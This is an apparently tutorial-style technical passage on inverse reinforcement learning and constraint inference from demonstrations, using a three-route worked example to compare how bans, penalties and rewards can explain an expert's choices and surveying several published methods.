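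The constant-reward hypothesis is weak because it doesn't predict B in particular. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that constant rewards cannot explain every behaviour in maximum-entropy models. With a constant reward, a noisily optimal expert would take each of the three routes a third of the time, and the chance of 20 trips in a row on B would be about 1 in 3.5 billion. But a perfectly optimal expert who breaks ties by habit could still take B every time.

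Adding bans on x and y to the constant reward removes the weakness. B is then the only permitted route, so even a noisily optimal expert takes it on every trip. The bans alone account for the expert's choice, and an observer can explain any recording the same way by banning everything the expert didn't visit.

Let a, b and c be the returns of the three routes. The traveller uses B, so B must be permitted, which leaves four possible sets of bans. With no bans, rewards fit the recordings only if b ≥ a and b ≥ c. A ban on x removes the condition b ≥ a, and a ban on y removes b ≥ c. With both bans, any returns fit. Each added ban therefore lets more rewards fit.

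### The set of all consistent rewards

Without bans, the same reasoning works in any finite environment. Ng and Russell characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition for rewards that depend only on the state. Call the expert's action in every state action 1. Then the expert's policy is optimal exactly when, for every state $i$ and every other action $a$,

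$$\big(P_1(i)-P_a(i)\big)\,(I-\gamma P_1)^{-1}R\;\ge\;0$$

Here $R$ lists the reward of each state, and $P_a(i)$ lists the probabilities of the next state after action $a$ in state $i$. $P_1$ is the matrix of these probabilities for the expert's actions. The product $(I-\gamma P_1)^{-1}R$ gives the value of starting in each state and following the expert's policy. The inequality therefore requires that no other action lead, on average, to more valuable states than the expert's action does. If every inequality is strict, the expert's policy is the only optimal one.

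The routes in the three-route example share the same start and goal, so the rewards there cancel out and can be anything. The reward at B's stop must still be at least as high as the rewards at x and y. The returns 10, 9 and 5 violate the condition on x, so explaining route B with them requires a ban or some other addition.

Each inequality restricts $R$ to one side of a plane through the origin, so the consistent rewards form a cone. Multiplying a consistent reward by a positive number, or adding two consistent rewards, gives another consistent reward. The cone always contains $R=0$, which Komanduru and Honorio call degenerate because it makes every policy optimal.

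*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a formula that generates every consistent reward for tasks with a fixed number of steps. The discounted version, for rewards that may depend on the action, is

$$r(s,a)=-A(s,a)\,\mathbb{1}\{\pi_E(a\mid s)=0\}+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

The observer can choose any non-negative number $A(s,a)$ for each action the expert never takes, and any number $V(s)$ for each state. These choices produce exactly the rewards that fit the demonstrations.

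$A$ is how much worse an untaken action is than the expert's own. For turning towards x, a value of 0 means the traveller is indifferent, 1 means a mild preference for B, and 1,000 means almost nothing would make the traveller go through x. As $A$ grows without limit, the preference approaches a ban. The recordings show only that $A$ isn't negative, so they are consistent with indifference, a preference of any strength, or a ban.

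The terms with $V$ move reward between states without changing which policies are best, which researchers call potential shaping. If we start from any consistent reward and raise $V$ by 1 at x alone, the reward for the step into x falls by 0.9 and the reward for the step out of x rises by 1. Discounted by one step, that extra 1 is worth 0.9 at the start, so route A's return is unchanged. An observer who looked only at the step into x would see an apparent penalty, although the traveller gets all of it back one step later.

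A noisily optimal expert takes every permitted action some of the time, and the frequencies show how much worse each one is than the best. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the theorem that even then, without constraints, behaviour determines the reward only up to potential shaping.

Some researchers now try to estimate the whole set of rewards consistent with the demonstrations instead of choosing one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) takes this approach and cites earlier work in which extra demonstrations from suboptimal experts shrank the set.

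### Corrections to a known reward

Knowing the task reward leaves a similar set. It now consists of the reward corrections Δr that make the expert optimal when added to the known reward $r$. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected return, under the corrected reward, of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the expert afterwards. Let $V(s)$ be the return of following the expert from the start. Yue and colleagues prove that Δr is feasible exactly when

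- $Q(s,a)=V(s)$ for every action the expert takes, and
- $Q(s,a)\le V(s)$ for every action the expert never takes.

These are the usual optimality conditions, applied to $r+\Delta r$ instead of $r$. Subtracting $r$ from each consistent reward therefore gives the feasible corrections.

In the example, the correction must lower route A by at least 1 relative to route B. It can do this by subtracting 1 from A, adding 1 to B, or subtracting 0.5 from A and adding 0.5 to B. It can also raise route C by up to 4 relative to B. A feasible correction can therefore leave x unchanged and explain the traveller's choice by something attractive at B's stop.

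If the observer allows only penalties, B can't have a bonus, so x must carry a penalty of at least 1. The conclusion depends on that restriction, because a bonus on B would fit the recordings equally well.

### How a constraint hides the reward

A low reward can hide a ban, as with y in the original example, and a ban or limit can also hide a reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show the latter using the two-action problem from the previous section, with its limit of three quarters on the second action. In this version the second action earns 2 instead of 1 and the entropy bonus has weight 1 instead of 0.5, but the expert behaves the same.

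The limit again holds the second action's share at 75 per cent. If the second action earned 3 or 100 instead, the expert would want to take it more often, but the share would stay the same. Behaviour would change only if the reward fell below ln 3 (about 1.10), because the expert would then choose the second action less than 75 per cent of the time even without the limit.

An observer who knows about the limit learns only that the second action's reward exceeds the first's by at least 1.10. If the observer ignores the limit and runs ordinary IRL, the estimated difference is exactly 1.10, although the true difference is 2.

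Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's general theorem covers any finite environment with known constraints. It gives three ways to alter a consistent reward while keeping the expert optimal. The observer can

- apply potential shaping,
- lower the reward of any action the expert never takes, or
- add any positive multiple of a constraint's cost function, if the expert's expected cost exactly equals the threshold.

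Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call a constraint active when the expert meets it with equality. An active constraint is not always binding, because the expert might behave the same way without it. If the second action earned 1.10 more than the first, the expert would take it 75 per cent of the time with or without the limit.

A hard constraint on x is always active, since the expert's expected cost and the threshold are both zero. The observer can therefore raise the reward at x without limit, and can lower it just as freely because the expert never goes there. If x is banned, the demonstrations give no information about what x would be worth to the expert.

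Some researchers infer the objective and the constraint together, because not knowing one makes the other harder to identify. In *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) treat both as unknown and write down the conditions that any locally optimal demonstration must satisfy. To classify a state, they use a solver to check whether any solution to these conditions makes the state safe and whether any makes it unsafe. If only one is possible, the state is guaranteed to be safe or unsafe accordingly. If both are possible, the answer is "unsure".

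If the rewards of the three routes are unknown, this test would label x "unsure", because returns of 8, 9 and 5 explain the trips if x is safe and returns of 10, 9 and 5 explain them if it isn't. It would also label y "unsure", but B's stop is safe because the traveller goes there. If the observer fixes the returns at 10, 9 and 5 and allows bans but no penalties, x becomes "guaranteed unsafe" and y remains "unsure".

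*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) considers several demonstrators, not necessarily optimal, who obey the same constraints but have different unknown rewards, such as drivers with different destinations and tastes. Their demonstrations are good evidence of what the constraints permit. If one traveller takes B and another takes C, both routes must be allowed. Any mixture of them must be allowed too, because if two policies stay within a limit on expected cost, so does any mixture of the two. These demonstrations don't show that x is forbidden, since perhaps neither traveller wanted to go there.

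### Why a constraint that doesn't bind leaves no trace

Suppose a driver has a favourite speed $m$ and the reward for driving at speed $v$ is $-(v-m)^2$. The road has a speed limit $L$. The driver goes at $m$ if the limit allows it and at $L$ otherwise, so the recorded speed is the smaller of $m$ and $L$.

If the recording shows a steady 130 km/h, the driver may prefer 130 and face a limit of 130 or higher, or no limit at all. Alternatively, the limit may be 130 and the driver may prefer 130 or any higher speed. The observer can tell that the lower of the two speeds is 130, but not whether it is the driver's preference or the limit.

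The conditions that Zhang and colleagues and Chou and colleagues use, called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, show why this happens in general. At each time step, an optimal trajectory has to balance three influences: the pull of the reward, the push of the constraint and the effect of the dynamics. The push of the constraint is its gradient times a multiplier $\lambda_t\ge 0$. Let $c$ be negative inside the limit and zero at the limit. Complementary slackness, now applied at each step, requires

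$$\lambda_t\, c(s_t,a_t)=0$$

$\lambda_t$ is therefore zero whenever the expert stays strictly within the constraint, and the trajectory then satisfies the same equations as it would without the constraint. For a driver with favourite speed $m$ and speed limit $L$, $\lambda$ is $2(m-L)$ when the limit binds. With a limit of 130, $\lambda$ is 40 for a favourite speed of 150 and 140 for a favourite speed of 200, but the recorded speed is 130 in both cases. With a favourite speed of 90, $\lambda$ is zero, and every limit above 90 gives the same recording.

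*Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (2023) shows what an observer needs to recover linear constraints in $n$ dimensions exactly. The observer must know how many constraints there are and at which recorded states each one binds, and each constraint must bind at $n$ linearly independent states. Even then, if the numerical limit is unknown, the observer can recover the constraint only up to scale. The paper calls these assumptions strong and develops a method for cases where the observer does not know where the constraints bind, or whether they do.

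Liu and colleagues' survey illustrates the same point with a grid in which the expert takes a detour. The path is consistent with three possible forbidden regions, one each in the top, middle and bottom rows. Only the middle one explains the extra steps. The other two have little effect on the route, so an observer could add or remove them freely.

With a noisily optimal expert, every ban changes behaviour a little. Suppose that the observer knows the returns 10, 9 and 5 and the ban on x, and that β = 1. If y is allowed, the expert takes route C on about 1.8 per cent of trips, so the chance that C never appears in 250 trips is only about 1 per cent. Its absence would therefore be good evidence of a ban on y. The evidence is much weaker if the observer doesn't know the return of C. If that return were 1 instead of 5, there would be about a 92 per cent chance that C never appeared in 250 trips,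 even with y allowed.

### Three questions to keep apart

The question "why does the expert never enter this state?" combines three questions, which researchers usually settle by assuming that they know the task reward, that the set of constraints is as small as possible, and that each constraint is absolute.

Whether the expert avoided the state for a reason beyond the task reward depends on what the state was worth. Suppose a traveller takes route B instead of A or C. If routes A, B and C return 10, 9 and 5, something besides the task reward kept the traveller off route A. If they return 8, 9 and 5, the task reward alone can explain the choice. Even in the first case, the reason need not be a rule, since the bridge on route A could have collapsed.

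**Which states does the reason cover?** The traveller may object to x itself, to the road leading to it, or to all unpaved roads, including this one. An observer can be right that there is a reason and wrong about which states it covers. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm correctly found that something was in the volunteers' way, but it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and marked three that were clear. The missed squares were already unlikely to be visited once the algorithm had marked the others, so marking them would have explained little more. Scobee and Sastry say that finding them would have required a lower stopping threshold, at the risk of marking more clear squares.

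**Is it a ban or a penalty?** This question arises only if there is a reason to avoid the state beyond the task reward, and answering the other two questions doesn't settle it. Suppose the observer knows that the routes return 10, 9 and 5, that the bridge is intact, and that the traveller objects only to x. By the Lagrangian argument, every penalty above 1 still fits the recordings, and so does a ban.

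## Assuming the task reward is known

Most researchers who infer constraints start from a fixed nominal reward. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) explain why in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*. If the objective is unknown and can include a constraint as a penalty, an observer can't tell whether a demonstrator took a detour to avoid the penalty or because the detour was better even without it. Once the objective is fixed, the observer can check whether the detour was better under that objective. The assumption is still common. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, let the learner observe the task reward but not the constraints.

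The observer uses the nominal reward to calculate what the expert earned, then looks for behaviour possible in the known environment that would have earned more. The observer infers that something outside the nominal reward ruled this behaviour out. In the three-route example, x needs an explanation because route A would have earned more than B, but y doesn't because route C would have earned less.

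### Sampling cheaper trajectories

Three routes are easy to compare, but a robot in open space has infinitely many possible paths, so Chou and colleagues sample them. Their objective is a quantity to minimise, such as path length, so a lower value means a higher return. The observer knows the robot's dynamics, the limits on its controls, and the start and goal of each task. If a demonstration is optimal, every trajectory that satisfies these conditions and has a lower objective value must break an unknown constraint.

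Chou and colleagues use hit-and-run sampling to find feasible trajectories with higher reward than the demonstration. The sampler starts from one such trajectory, picks a random direction in which to change it, moves a random distance that keeps it feasible and higher in reward than the demonstration, and repeats. They then divide the space into cells, and a solver marks each cell safe or unsafe so that every cell on a demonstration is safe and every higher-reward trajectory passes through at least one unsafe cell. A cell is guaranteed unsafe if no marking that follows these rules makes it safe.

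If a trajectory has a higher task reward than the demonstration, the observer learns only that something along it is forbidden. If route A had two stops, the observer would know that at least one was forbidden, but not which. For a path of ten states with a safe start and goal, this excludes at most 1 in 256 of the possible sets of unsafe cells. Chou and colleagues therefore also change just one point of a demonstration. If the change raises the reward, the new point must be forbidden, which excludes up to half of the possible sets.

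They illustrate the value of cheaper trajectories on a five-by-five grid with a U-shaped forbidden region. There are about 33.6 million ways to choose which of the 25 cells are forbidden. The number that remains consistent falls as the expert demonstrates more shortest paths:

| Evidence | 1 demonstration | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Demonstrations and cheaper trajectories | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

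The last three candidates differ in two cells. No task on this grid can distinguish them, because no higher-reward trajectory passes through only one of those cells.

Chou and colleagues also prove that if a robot moves at most a distance Δx per time step, the method can guarantee that a state is unsafe only if it lies within Δx of the forbidden region's edge. To be certain that one state on a trajectory with higher reward than the demonstration is unsafe, the observer must know that all the others are safe, so the unsafe state must be one step away from a safe one. For a robot that moves at most half a metre per step around a building 20 metres wide, only states in the outer half metre can be proven unsafe. In continuous time, this layer shrinks to the boundary itself.

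The evidence from a demonstration also depends on the objective. If the objective is to minimize path length, an expert driving straight along a wall gives no evidence about the wall, because no path is shorter than a straight line.

These guarantees also require a nearly optimal expert. If a 100-metre demonstration may be up to 10 per cent longer than the best permitted path, only paths shorter than about 91 metres are certain to break a constraint. In a test with human drivers in a simulator, Chou and colleagues used probabilities instead. They treated any trajectory below 90 per cent of the demonstration's cost as certainly unsafe, and lowered the probability of being unsafe linearly to zero at 100 per cent. The error was the highest in any of their experiments, which they expected because some labels would be wrong.

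### Sorting actions by their advantage

In a finite environment, the observer can test one action at a time. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use the reward advantage

$$\mathrm{Adv}(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

Here $Q$ and $V$ have the same meaning as in the previous section, but for the nominal reward without any correction. A lemma then sorts all actions into three groups:

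| Group | Does the expert take it? | Advantage | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-consistent | yes | any | equal to the expert's |
| Constraint-violating | no | positive | higher than the expert's |
| Non-critical | no | zero or negative | no higher than the expert's |

At the start of the three-route example, turning towards x has an advantage of 10 − 9 = 1 and is constraint-violating, while turning towards y has an advantage of 5 − 9 = −4 and is non-critical. Yue and colleagues (2025) explain that if turning towards x broke no constraint, the expert could have earned more by doing it. For a hard constraint, the cost of a violating action can be its advantage times any positive number, so the lemma doesn't determine the size of the cost.

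The lemma assumes either a hard constraint or a soft constraint with a deterministic expert. If the expert instead takes route A on one trip in five, the average cost is 0.2, but the turn towards x has a cost of 1 and the turn towards B has a cost of 0. Neither equals the average, so the condition in the first row of the table does not hold.

The third row is stronger than the demonstrations justify. It sets the cost of turning towards y to exactly zero, because costs are never negative and the expert's total is zero, but a ban on y would fit the trips equally well. The zero cost follows from the 2024 paper's definition of a feasible cost function, which admits only cost functions that mark as few actions as possible. The 2025 paper repeats the lemma but omits this requirement from its definition, so a ban on y is also feasible under that definition.

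The 2024 paper is also inconsistent about ties. In its informal explanation, a path that earns exactly as much as the expert's and doesn't overlap with it must break a constraint, but in the lemma such actions are non-critical. The lemma's treatment is better, because a traveller with two equally good routes may take the same one every day out of habit.

### Testing small changes to the expert's actions

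Zhang and colleagues apply the test without knowing the dynamics. They train a dynamics model on the expert's recordings, randomly change the expert's actions over stretches of 24 steps, and use the model to predict where the altered actions lead. They keep an altered stretch if it earns more than the original actions, counting both the reward during the stretch and an estimate of what the robot can still earn afterwards. Without that estimate, they would keep changes that earn slightly more during the stretch but leave the robot in a state where it can earn less later.

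They prove that, with a perfectly optimal expert and exact models, any stretch that earns more must break the constraint somewhere. If it didn't, the expert could have followed it, continued as well as the constraint permits, and earned more overall.

Real models are not exact, so the researchers compared the altered stretches they kept with the hidden constraints in five simulated robot tasks. In each task, between 92 and 100 per cent of the stretches contained a violation. Violations often came late. In the Half Cheetah task, which restricts the robot's position, none of the stretches broke the constraint at the first step, but 83 per cent did at the last. The violation rates are high partly because violations were common anyway. In the Walker task, 97 per cent of the states in the stretches broke the constraint, but so did about 74 per cent of those in a comparison set of flawed behaviour.

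Zhang and colleagues then train a neural network to classify states as safe or unsafe. They use the altered stretches to determine which states to rule out, and the KKT conditions to determine which states around the expert's to permit. They compare their method with ICSDICE, which also receives recordings of behaviour that may break the constraint.

In four simulated mazes, the predicted and true forbidden regions overlapped by 0.707 on average, against 0.425 for ICSDICE (1 is a perfect match). In the robot tasks, policies trained with the learned constraint had 34.6 to 96.8 per cent fewer violations. The largest drop was for an Ant robot with a speed limit, from 87.5 to 2.8 violating steps per thousand, while its return fell from 1,257 to 1,130. The smallest drop was for Half Cheetah, from 83.0 to 54.3.

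They also trained the network on each source of evidence alone. When trained only on the altered stretches, it ranked unsafe states above safe ones well, but it rejected every transition in the comparison set, and the resulting policies earned almost no reward. When trained only on the KKT conditions, it ranked states at close to chance in four of the five tasks and was usually too permissive. Alternatives that would have earned more therefore help show which states are worse, but the observer still needs the expert's behaviour to place the boundary.

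The nominal reward can also lead the policy that a robot learns afterwards into unsafe states. A high return on a path the demonstrator did not take is evidence of a constraint, but it also gives a reward-maximising policy an incentive to take that path. Papadopoulos and Vouros warn that if a classifier gives a state about a 50 per cent chance of being safe, a large task reward may still lead the policy through it. Their method limits the estimated value of actions in such states to that of similar actions in the demonstrations.

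### What a known reward leaves open

All of these tests classify an alternative as breaking a constraint if it would have earned more than the expert's choice, because their proofs assume that the expert obeys a constraint. If the expert might be maximising a penalised reward, the same evidence gives only a lower bound on the penalty. With returns of 10, 9 and 5, the evidence rules out any penalty on x below 1, but a ban on x and every penalty above 1 fit it equally well.

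When the expert gives up more reward to avoid x, the minimum penalty that explains the choice rises, but there is still no maximum. If route A returned 1,000, the penalty would have to be at least 991. The observer would know that the expert gives up a lot to avoid x, but not that the expert would give up any amount, however large.

Zhang and colleagues knew that each simulated expert obeyed a constraint, so their experiments measure how well the method locates the constraint, not whether it can tell a constraint from a penalty. An expert with a large enough penalty could have produced nearly the same recordings, and the method would still have returned a constraint.

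### Where nominal rewards come from

The observer needs a source for the numbers 10, 9 and 5. Scobee and Sastry use two sources, a generic reward and a baseline reward learned from earlier recordings, and either can be wrong.

A generic reward omits some of what the traveller cares about. Suppose the observer ranks routes by travel time and C is the fastest, but the traveller rides a bicycle and C climbs a steep hill. The observer values C at 11, although it is worth only 5 to the traveller. Under the observer's reward, both A and C would have earned more than B, so in the test y looks forbidden as well as x.

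A baseline reward accounts for the hill if the same cyclist made the earlier trips, but it can also include the effects of old rules. Scobee and Sastry describe the constraints they infer as changes relative to the baseline. If x was already banned during the earlier trips, the cyclist would never have taken route A, and ordinary IRL might assign the routes returns of 8, 9 and 5. Route B would then have the highest return, so the test would not detect the ban in the later recordings.

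### When the nominal reward is wrong

Assume again that the routes are really worth 10, 9 and 5 to the traveller, and that the only rule is a ban on x.

| Observer's values for A, B, C | Routes that beat B | States that look forbidden | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 5 | A | x | correct |
| 20, 18, 10 | A | x | correct |
| 10, 9, 11 | A and C | x and y | false ban on y |
| 8, 9, 5 | none | none | misses the ban on x |
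| 10, 12, 5 | none | none | misses the ban on x |

Doubling every return does not change the result, because the test depends only on which routes beat B. How much error the test tolerates depends on how far each route's return is from B's. An error of more than 1 in the difference between A and B is enough to make the test miss the ban on x, while it would take an error of more than 4 to make it infer a false ban on y.

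More recordings don't correct a wrongly inferred ban, and can make the observer more confident in it. Suppose the observer values C at 11, already accepts the ban on x, and assumes a noisily optimal expert with β = 1. If y were allowed, the expert would take B on only about 12 per cent of trips, and the chance of 20 trips in a row on B would be about 1 in 3 billion billion. After seeing 20 such trips, the observer would conclude that y is almost certainly forbidden.

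If the traveller really is noisy and C has a true return of 5, C would appear about once in 56 trips, and a single such trip would show that y is not banned. A perfectly optimal traveller would never take C, so the recordings would never contradict the ban.

Small errors in the reward can matter even if its values look accurate. Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with a neural network trained to predict it. The KKT conditions depend on how the reward changes with the state and action, and a network can predict the values well while getting these slopes wrong. They therefore trained a second network to match the slopes too. The table gives the average number of violating steps for policies trained with the resulting constraints:

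| Task | True reward | Learned values | Learned values and slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 2.8 | 7.1 | 2.3 |
| Ant, joint limit | 15.3 | 89.4 | 67.0 |
| Hopper | 17.6 | 65.1 | 37.3 |
| Half Cheetah | 54.3 | 133.5 | 51.1 |
| Walker | 74.3 | 138.0 | 100.2 |

Learning only the values led to more violations in every task. Matching the slopes helped in every task, but the correct slopes came from the true reward, so an observer who didn't know the reward couldn't train the second network this way.

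The test also fails if the expert doesn't fully optimise the nominal reward. In a 2020 paper, Chou and colleagues recorded five human demonstrations in virtual reality of a robot arm delivering drinks at a bar. They assumed that the aim was to minimise the arm's joint movement. For comparison, they ran a method that samples trajectories with less joint movement than the demonstrations, and its accuracy dipped because some of those trajectories were actually safe.

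### Allowing for an uncertain reward

The 2020 method by Chou and colleagues, which infers the objective and the constraint together, lets an observer who is unsure of the objective's weights give a range for each one. The observer can then conclude that a state is unsafe only if it comes out unsafe under every allowed set of weights. As Chou and colleagues point out, uncertainty about the objective can therefore only reduce what the observer learns.

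In the three-route example, suppose the observer knows that B returns 9, A returns between 9.5 and 12, and C returns between 4 and 11. If only bans and the task reward can affect the demonstrator's choice, the observer can still conclude that x is unsafe, because A returns more than B throughout its range. The observer is unsure about y, and so avoids the false ban it inferred when C was fixed at 11. If A's range started at 8 instead, the observer would be unsure about x as well.

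When the reward weights are unknown, how much an observer can learn about a constraint depends on which behaviour the possible weights can explain, not on how many weights there are. Chou and colleagues show this with demonstrations that go around a box. In one version, the objective has two weights, each between −5 and 5. Negative weights favour long paths, which could explain the detour even without a box, so the method learns nothing. In the other version, there are 20 weights between 0.001 and 5. These all favour short paths, so only an obstacle can explain the detour, and the method recovers the box exactly.

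They also tested the method on a simulated quadrotor carrying a delicate load between buildings, with 23 unknown constraint parameters and six demonstrations. The true weights were all 1, but the method was given only a range of 0.01 to 3. A sampling method given the exact weights did about as well on some simple limits, such as those on angular velocity, but struggled to locate the buildings because informative higher-reward trajectories were hard to find for a system with such complicated dynamics.

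The method's range of possible objectives included the quadrotor's true objective. An observer of the cyclist could consider every possible weight on travel time and distance and still wrongly infer that y is banned, because neither quantity measures the hill.

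## Preferring the smallest set of constraints

An observer who knows that the three routes return 10, 9 and 5 can explain the trips along B with a ban on x alone or with bans on both x and y. Banning only x seems more sensible, but banning both fits the trips better, because a noisily optimal expert with β = 1 takes B on 98.2 per cent of trips if only x is forbidden and on every trip if both are.

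### Why the largest set fits best

The same thing happens in any environment without chance events. If a constraint set $C$ permits all $N$ recorded trajectories, their joint probability is

$$P(\mathcal{D}\mid C)=\frac{1}{Z(C)^N}\prod_{i=1}^{N}e^{\beta R(\xi_i)}$$

If a candidate constraint set $C$ forbids any demonstration, the demonstrations have zero probability under $C$. Otherwise, their probability is the product of $e^{\beta R}$ over the demonstrations, divided by $Z(C)$ once for each demonstration, where $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{\beta R}$ over all permitted trajectories. The product is the same for every candidate set, so the most likely set is the one with the smallest $Z$ among those that permit every demonstration, as *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) points out. Adding a constraint can only remove terms from $Z$.

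| Forbidden | $Z$ | Share of trips on B | Chance of 20 trips in a row on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 30,278 | 26.8% | 1 in 280 billion |
| y | 30,130 | 26.9% | 1 in 255 billion |
| x | 8,251 | 98.2% | 70% |
| x and y | 8,103 | 100% | 100% |

Scobee and Sastry note that if any set of state-action pairs can be the constraint, the best fit forbids every pair that doesn't appear in the demonstrations. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (2021) extends their method to environments with chance events and gives each constrained state a numerical limit. The best fit is again the strictest limit that rules out no demonstration.

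A constraint that forbids everything the expert didn't do is useless for most purposes. Suppose a driver commutes along 12 of a city's 10,000 streets. The best-fitting explanation is that the other 9,988 are closed, and a self-driving car that followed this constraint could only repeat the commute. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy et al., 2023) attributes the problem to noise in the model. A learner that spreads its probability over every reachable state will sometimes enter states the expert never entered, and the algorithm can always match the demonstrations better by forbidding those states. The resulting constraint forbids them whether or not they are unsafe, so it is likely to work poorly when the task changes.

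Researchers therefore look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the demonstrations. Liu and colleagues describe this as the general goal of ICRL in their benchmark, and Yue and colleagues built a similar preference into their 2024 definition of a feasible cost function.

### Adding one constraint at a time

Scobee and Sastry consider three ways to avoid forbidding everything. One is to allow only a short list of plausible constraints. This helped in experiments by Kim and colleagues, who trained a simulated Ant robot under a speed limit and, separately, under a limit on its position. When they allowed only constraints linear in the robot's speed or position, their method recovered both limits from a single task. However, the observer has to know in advance what kind of rule to look for.

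Another way to favor smaller sets is to subtract an amount from the measure of fit for each constraint. This is difficult because the number of sets to compare doubles with each additional candidate constraint. On a grid of 81 cells, there are about 2.4 trillion trillion possible sets of forbidden cells.

Scobee and Sastry chose the third way, adding constraints one at a time and stopping early. Each candidate, which they call a minimal constraint, forbids one state, one action in every state, or one feature. A feature is a property that state-action pairs can share, such as "on an unpaved road".

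For each candidate constraint, the algorithm computes how a noisily optimal expert would behave without the constraint and what share of the expert's trajectories the constraint would remove. The larger this share, the more $Z$ falls. The algorithm discards any candidate that would remove a demonstration and picks the one that removes the largest share. It counts each trajectory once, even if the trajectory returns to the same state many times.

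| Candidate | Share of trips removed | Permits the demonstrations? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on x | 72.7% | yes |
| Ban on y | 0.5% | yes |
| Ban on B's stop | 26.8% | no |
| Ban on unpaved roads, if x and y are on them | 73.2% | yes |

Without the last row, the algorithm chooses the ban on x. If the observer's list of features includes unpaved roads, the algorithm chooses the ban on unpaved roads, because this also removes the few trips through y. It counts a feature as one constraint however many states the feature covers. Whether the algorithm infers that y is forbidden therefore depends on how the observer describes the roads, even though the recordings are the same.

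After each choice, the algorithm recalculates the expert's behaviour with the new constraint in place and repeats the ranking. Finding the best combination is an instance of the maximum coverage problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves all large cases efficiently. Scobee and Sastry instead prove a bound for their one-at-a-time method. After $i$ steps, the chosen constraints remove at least

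$$1-\left(\frac{i-1}{i}\right)^{i}$$

of the probability that the best $i$ constraints would remove. This is 100 per cent for one constraint, 75 per cent for two and 70 per cent for three, and it never falls below 63 per cent. The reason is that the best $i$ constraints together cover everything still missing from the optimum, so at least one of them covers $1/i$ of it. The algorithm's next choice does at least as well, so each step closes at least $1/i$ of the gap.

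The bound concerns probability, and the final set can still be larger than necessary. Suppose an expert always takes a route with probability 0.3, and the alternatives have probabilities 0.2, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.15. State p lies on one 0.2 route and one 0.15 route, q lies on the other two, and r lies on both 0.2 routes. Banning p and q would remove all the alternatives. But the algorithm bans r first, because that removes 0.4 while banning p or q removes only 0.35. It must then ban both p and q to remove the two 0.15 routes, which makes three bans instead of two.

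### The stopping rule

Scobee and Sastry decide when to stop with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the recorded distribution of trajectories:

$$D_{KL}=\sum_{\xi}P_{\mathcal{D}}(\xi)\,\ln\frac{P_{\mathcal{D}}(\xi)}{P_C(\xi)}$$

$P_{\mathcal{D}}(\xi)$ is the share of recordings that follow trajectory $\xi$, and $P_C(\xi)$ is its probability under the constraints chosen so far. The algorithm stops when the next constraint would reduce the divergence by no more than a threshold, which Scobee and Sastry set to 0.1 in their main results.

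If every recorded trip takes B, the divergence is the negative logarithm of B's predicted probability. It is 1.32 with no constraint and 0.02 with a ban on x. Also banning y would reduce it by only 0.02, so the search stops with only x banned.

A new constraint that permits the demonstrations raises the probability of every demonstrated trip by the same factor. If the constraint removes a share $m$ of the trips the model currently predicts, the divergence falls by $-\ln(1-m)$. With a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm therefore forbids something if no demonstration includes it and the model predicts it on more than 9.5 per cent of trips.

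Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, use a similar search and cite an effective range of 0.01 to 2 for the threshold. The three-route example gives three different answers within this range:

| Threshold | Minimum share of predicted trips | Forbidden states |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | x and y |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | x |
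| 2 | 86.5% | none |

The rule doesn't depend on the number of trips. Scobee and Sastry chose the KL divergence because the probability of a whole set of demonstrations shrinks as the set grows, even if each demonstration is equally well explained. As a result, the algorithm gives the same answer for 20 trips along B as for 20,000. If y were permitted and the noise model were right, about 360 of the 20,000 trips would go through y. Their absence would be overwhelming evidence of a ban, but the algorithm would still leave y unmarked.

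An observer who used Bayes' rule and gave each state a 1 per cent prior chance of being forbidden would reach a different conclusion. After four trips along B, a ban on x would be more likely than not, and after about 250, so would a ban on y. The posterior probability measures how likely a constraint is to exist, while the KL reduction measures how much it would change the expert's behaviour. The Bayesian approach relies more heavily on the noise model. If y is allowed but the expert always takes the best route, the observer will eventually conclude that y is forbidden.

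The KL rule can produce the same kind of error. Suppose x is permitted and route A returns 7, so the expert has no reason to prefer it to B. A noisily optimal expert would still take A on 11.7 per cent of trips. This is above the 9.5 per cent cut-off, so the algorithm marks x as forbidden if no recording goes through x. The chance of that error is 29 per cent with ten recordings from such an expert, and it is certain with a perfectly optimal one. Comparing returns directly, as in the previous section, would avoid the error because A returns less than B.

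### Missed and false bans in experiments

Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on a 9-by-9 grid. The expert moves one cell at a time, in any of eight directions, from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, and the reward favours short paths. The true environment forbids certain states, actions and features. From 100 simulated demonstrations, the algorithm selected a feature constraint, then an action constraint, then state constraints, all of them correct. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. An expert heading for the bottom-right corner would rarely make that move anyway, so the ban barely affects its behaviour.

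They also varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging over ten random draws for each setting. False constraints became more common as the threshold fell and less common as the number of demonstrations grew. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model matched the demonstrations closely, but many of its constraints were false.

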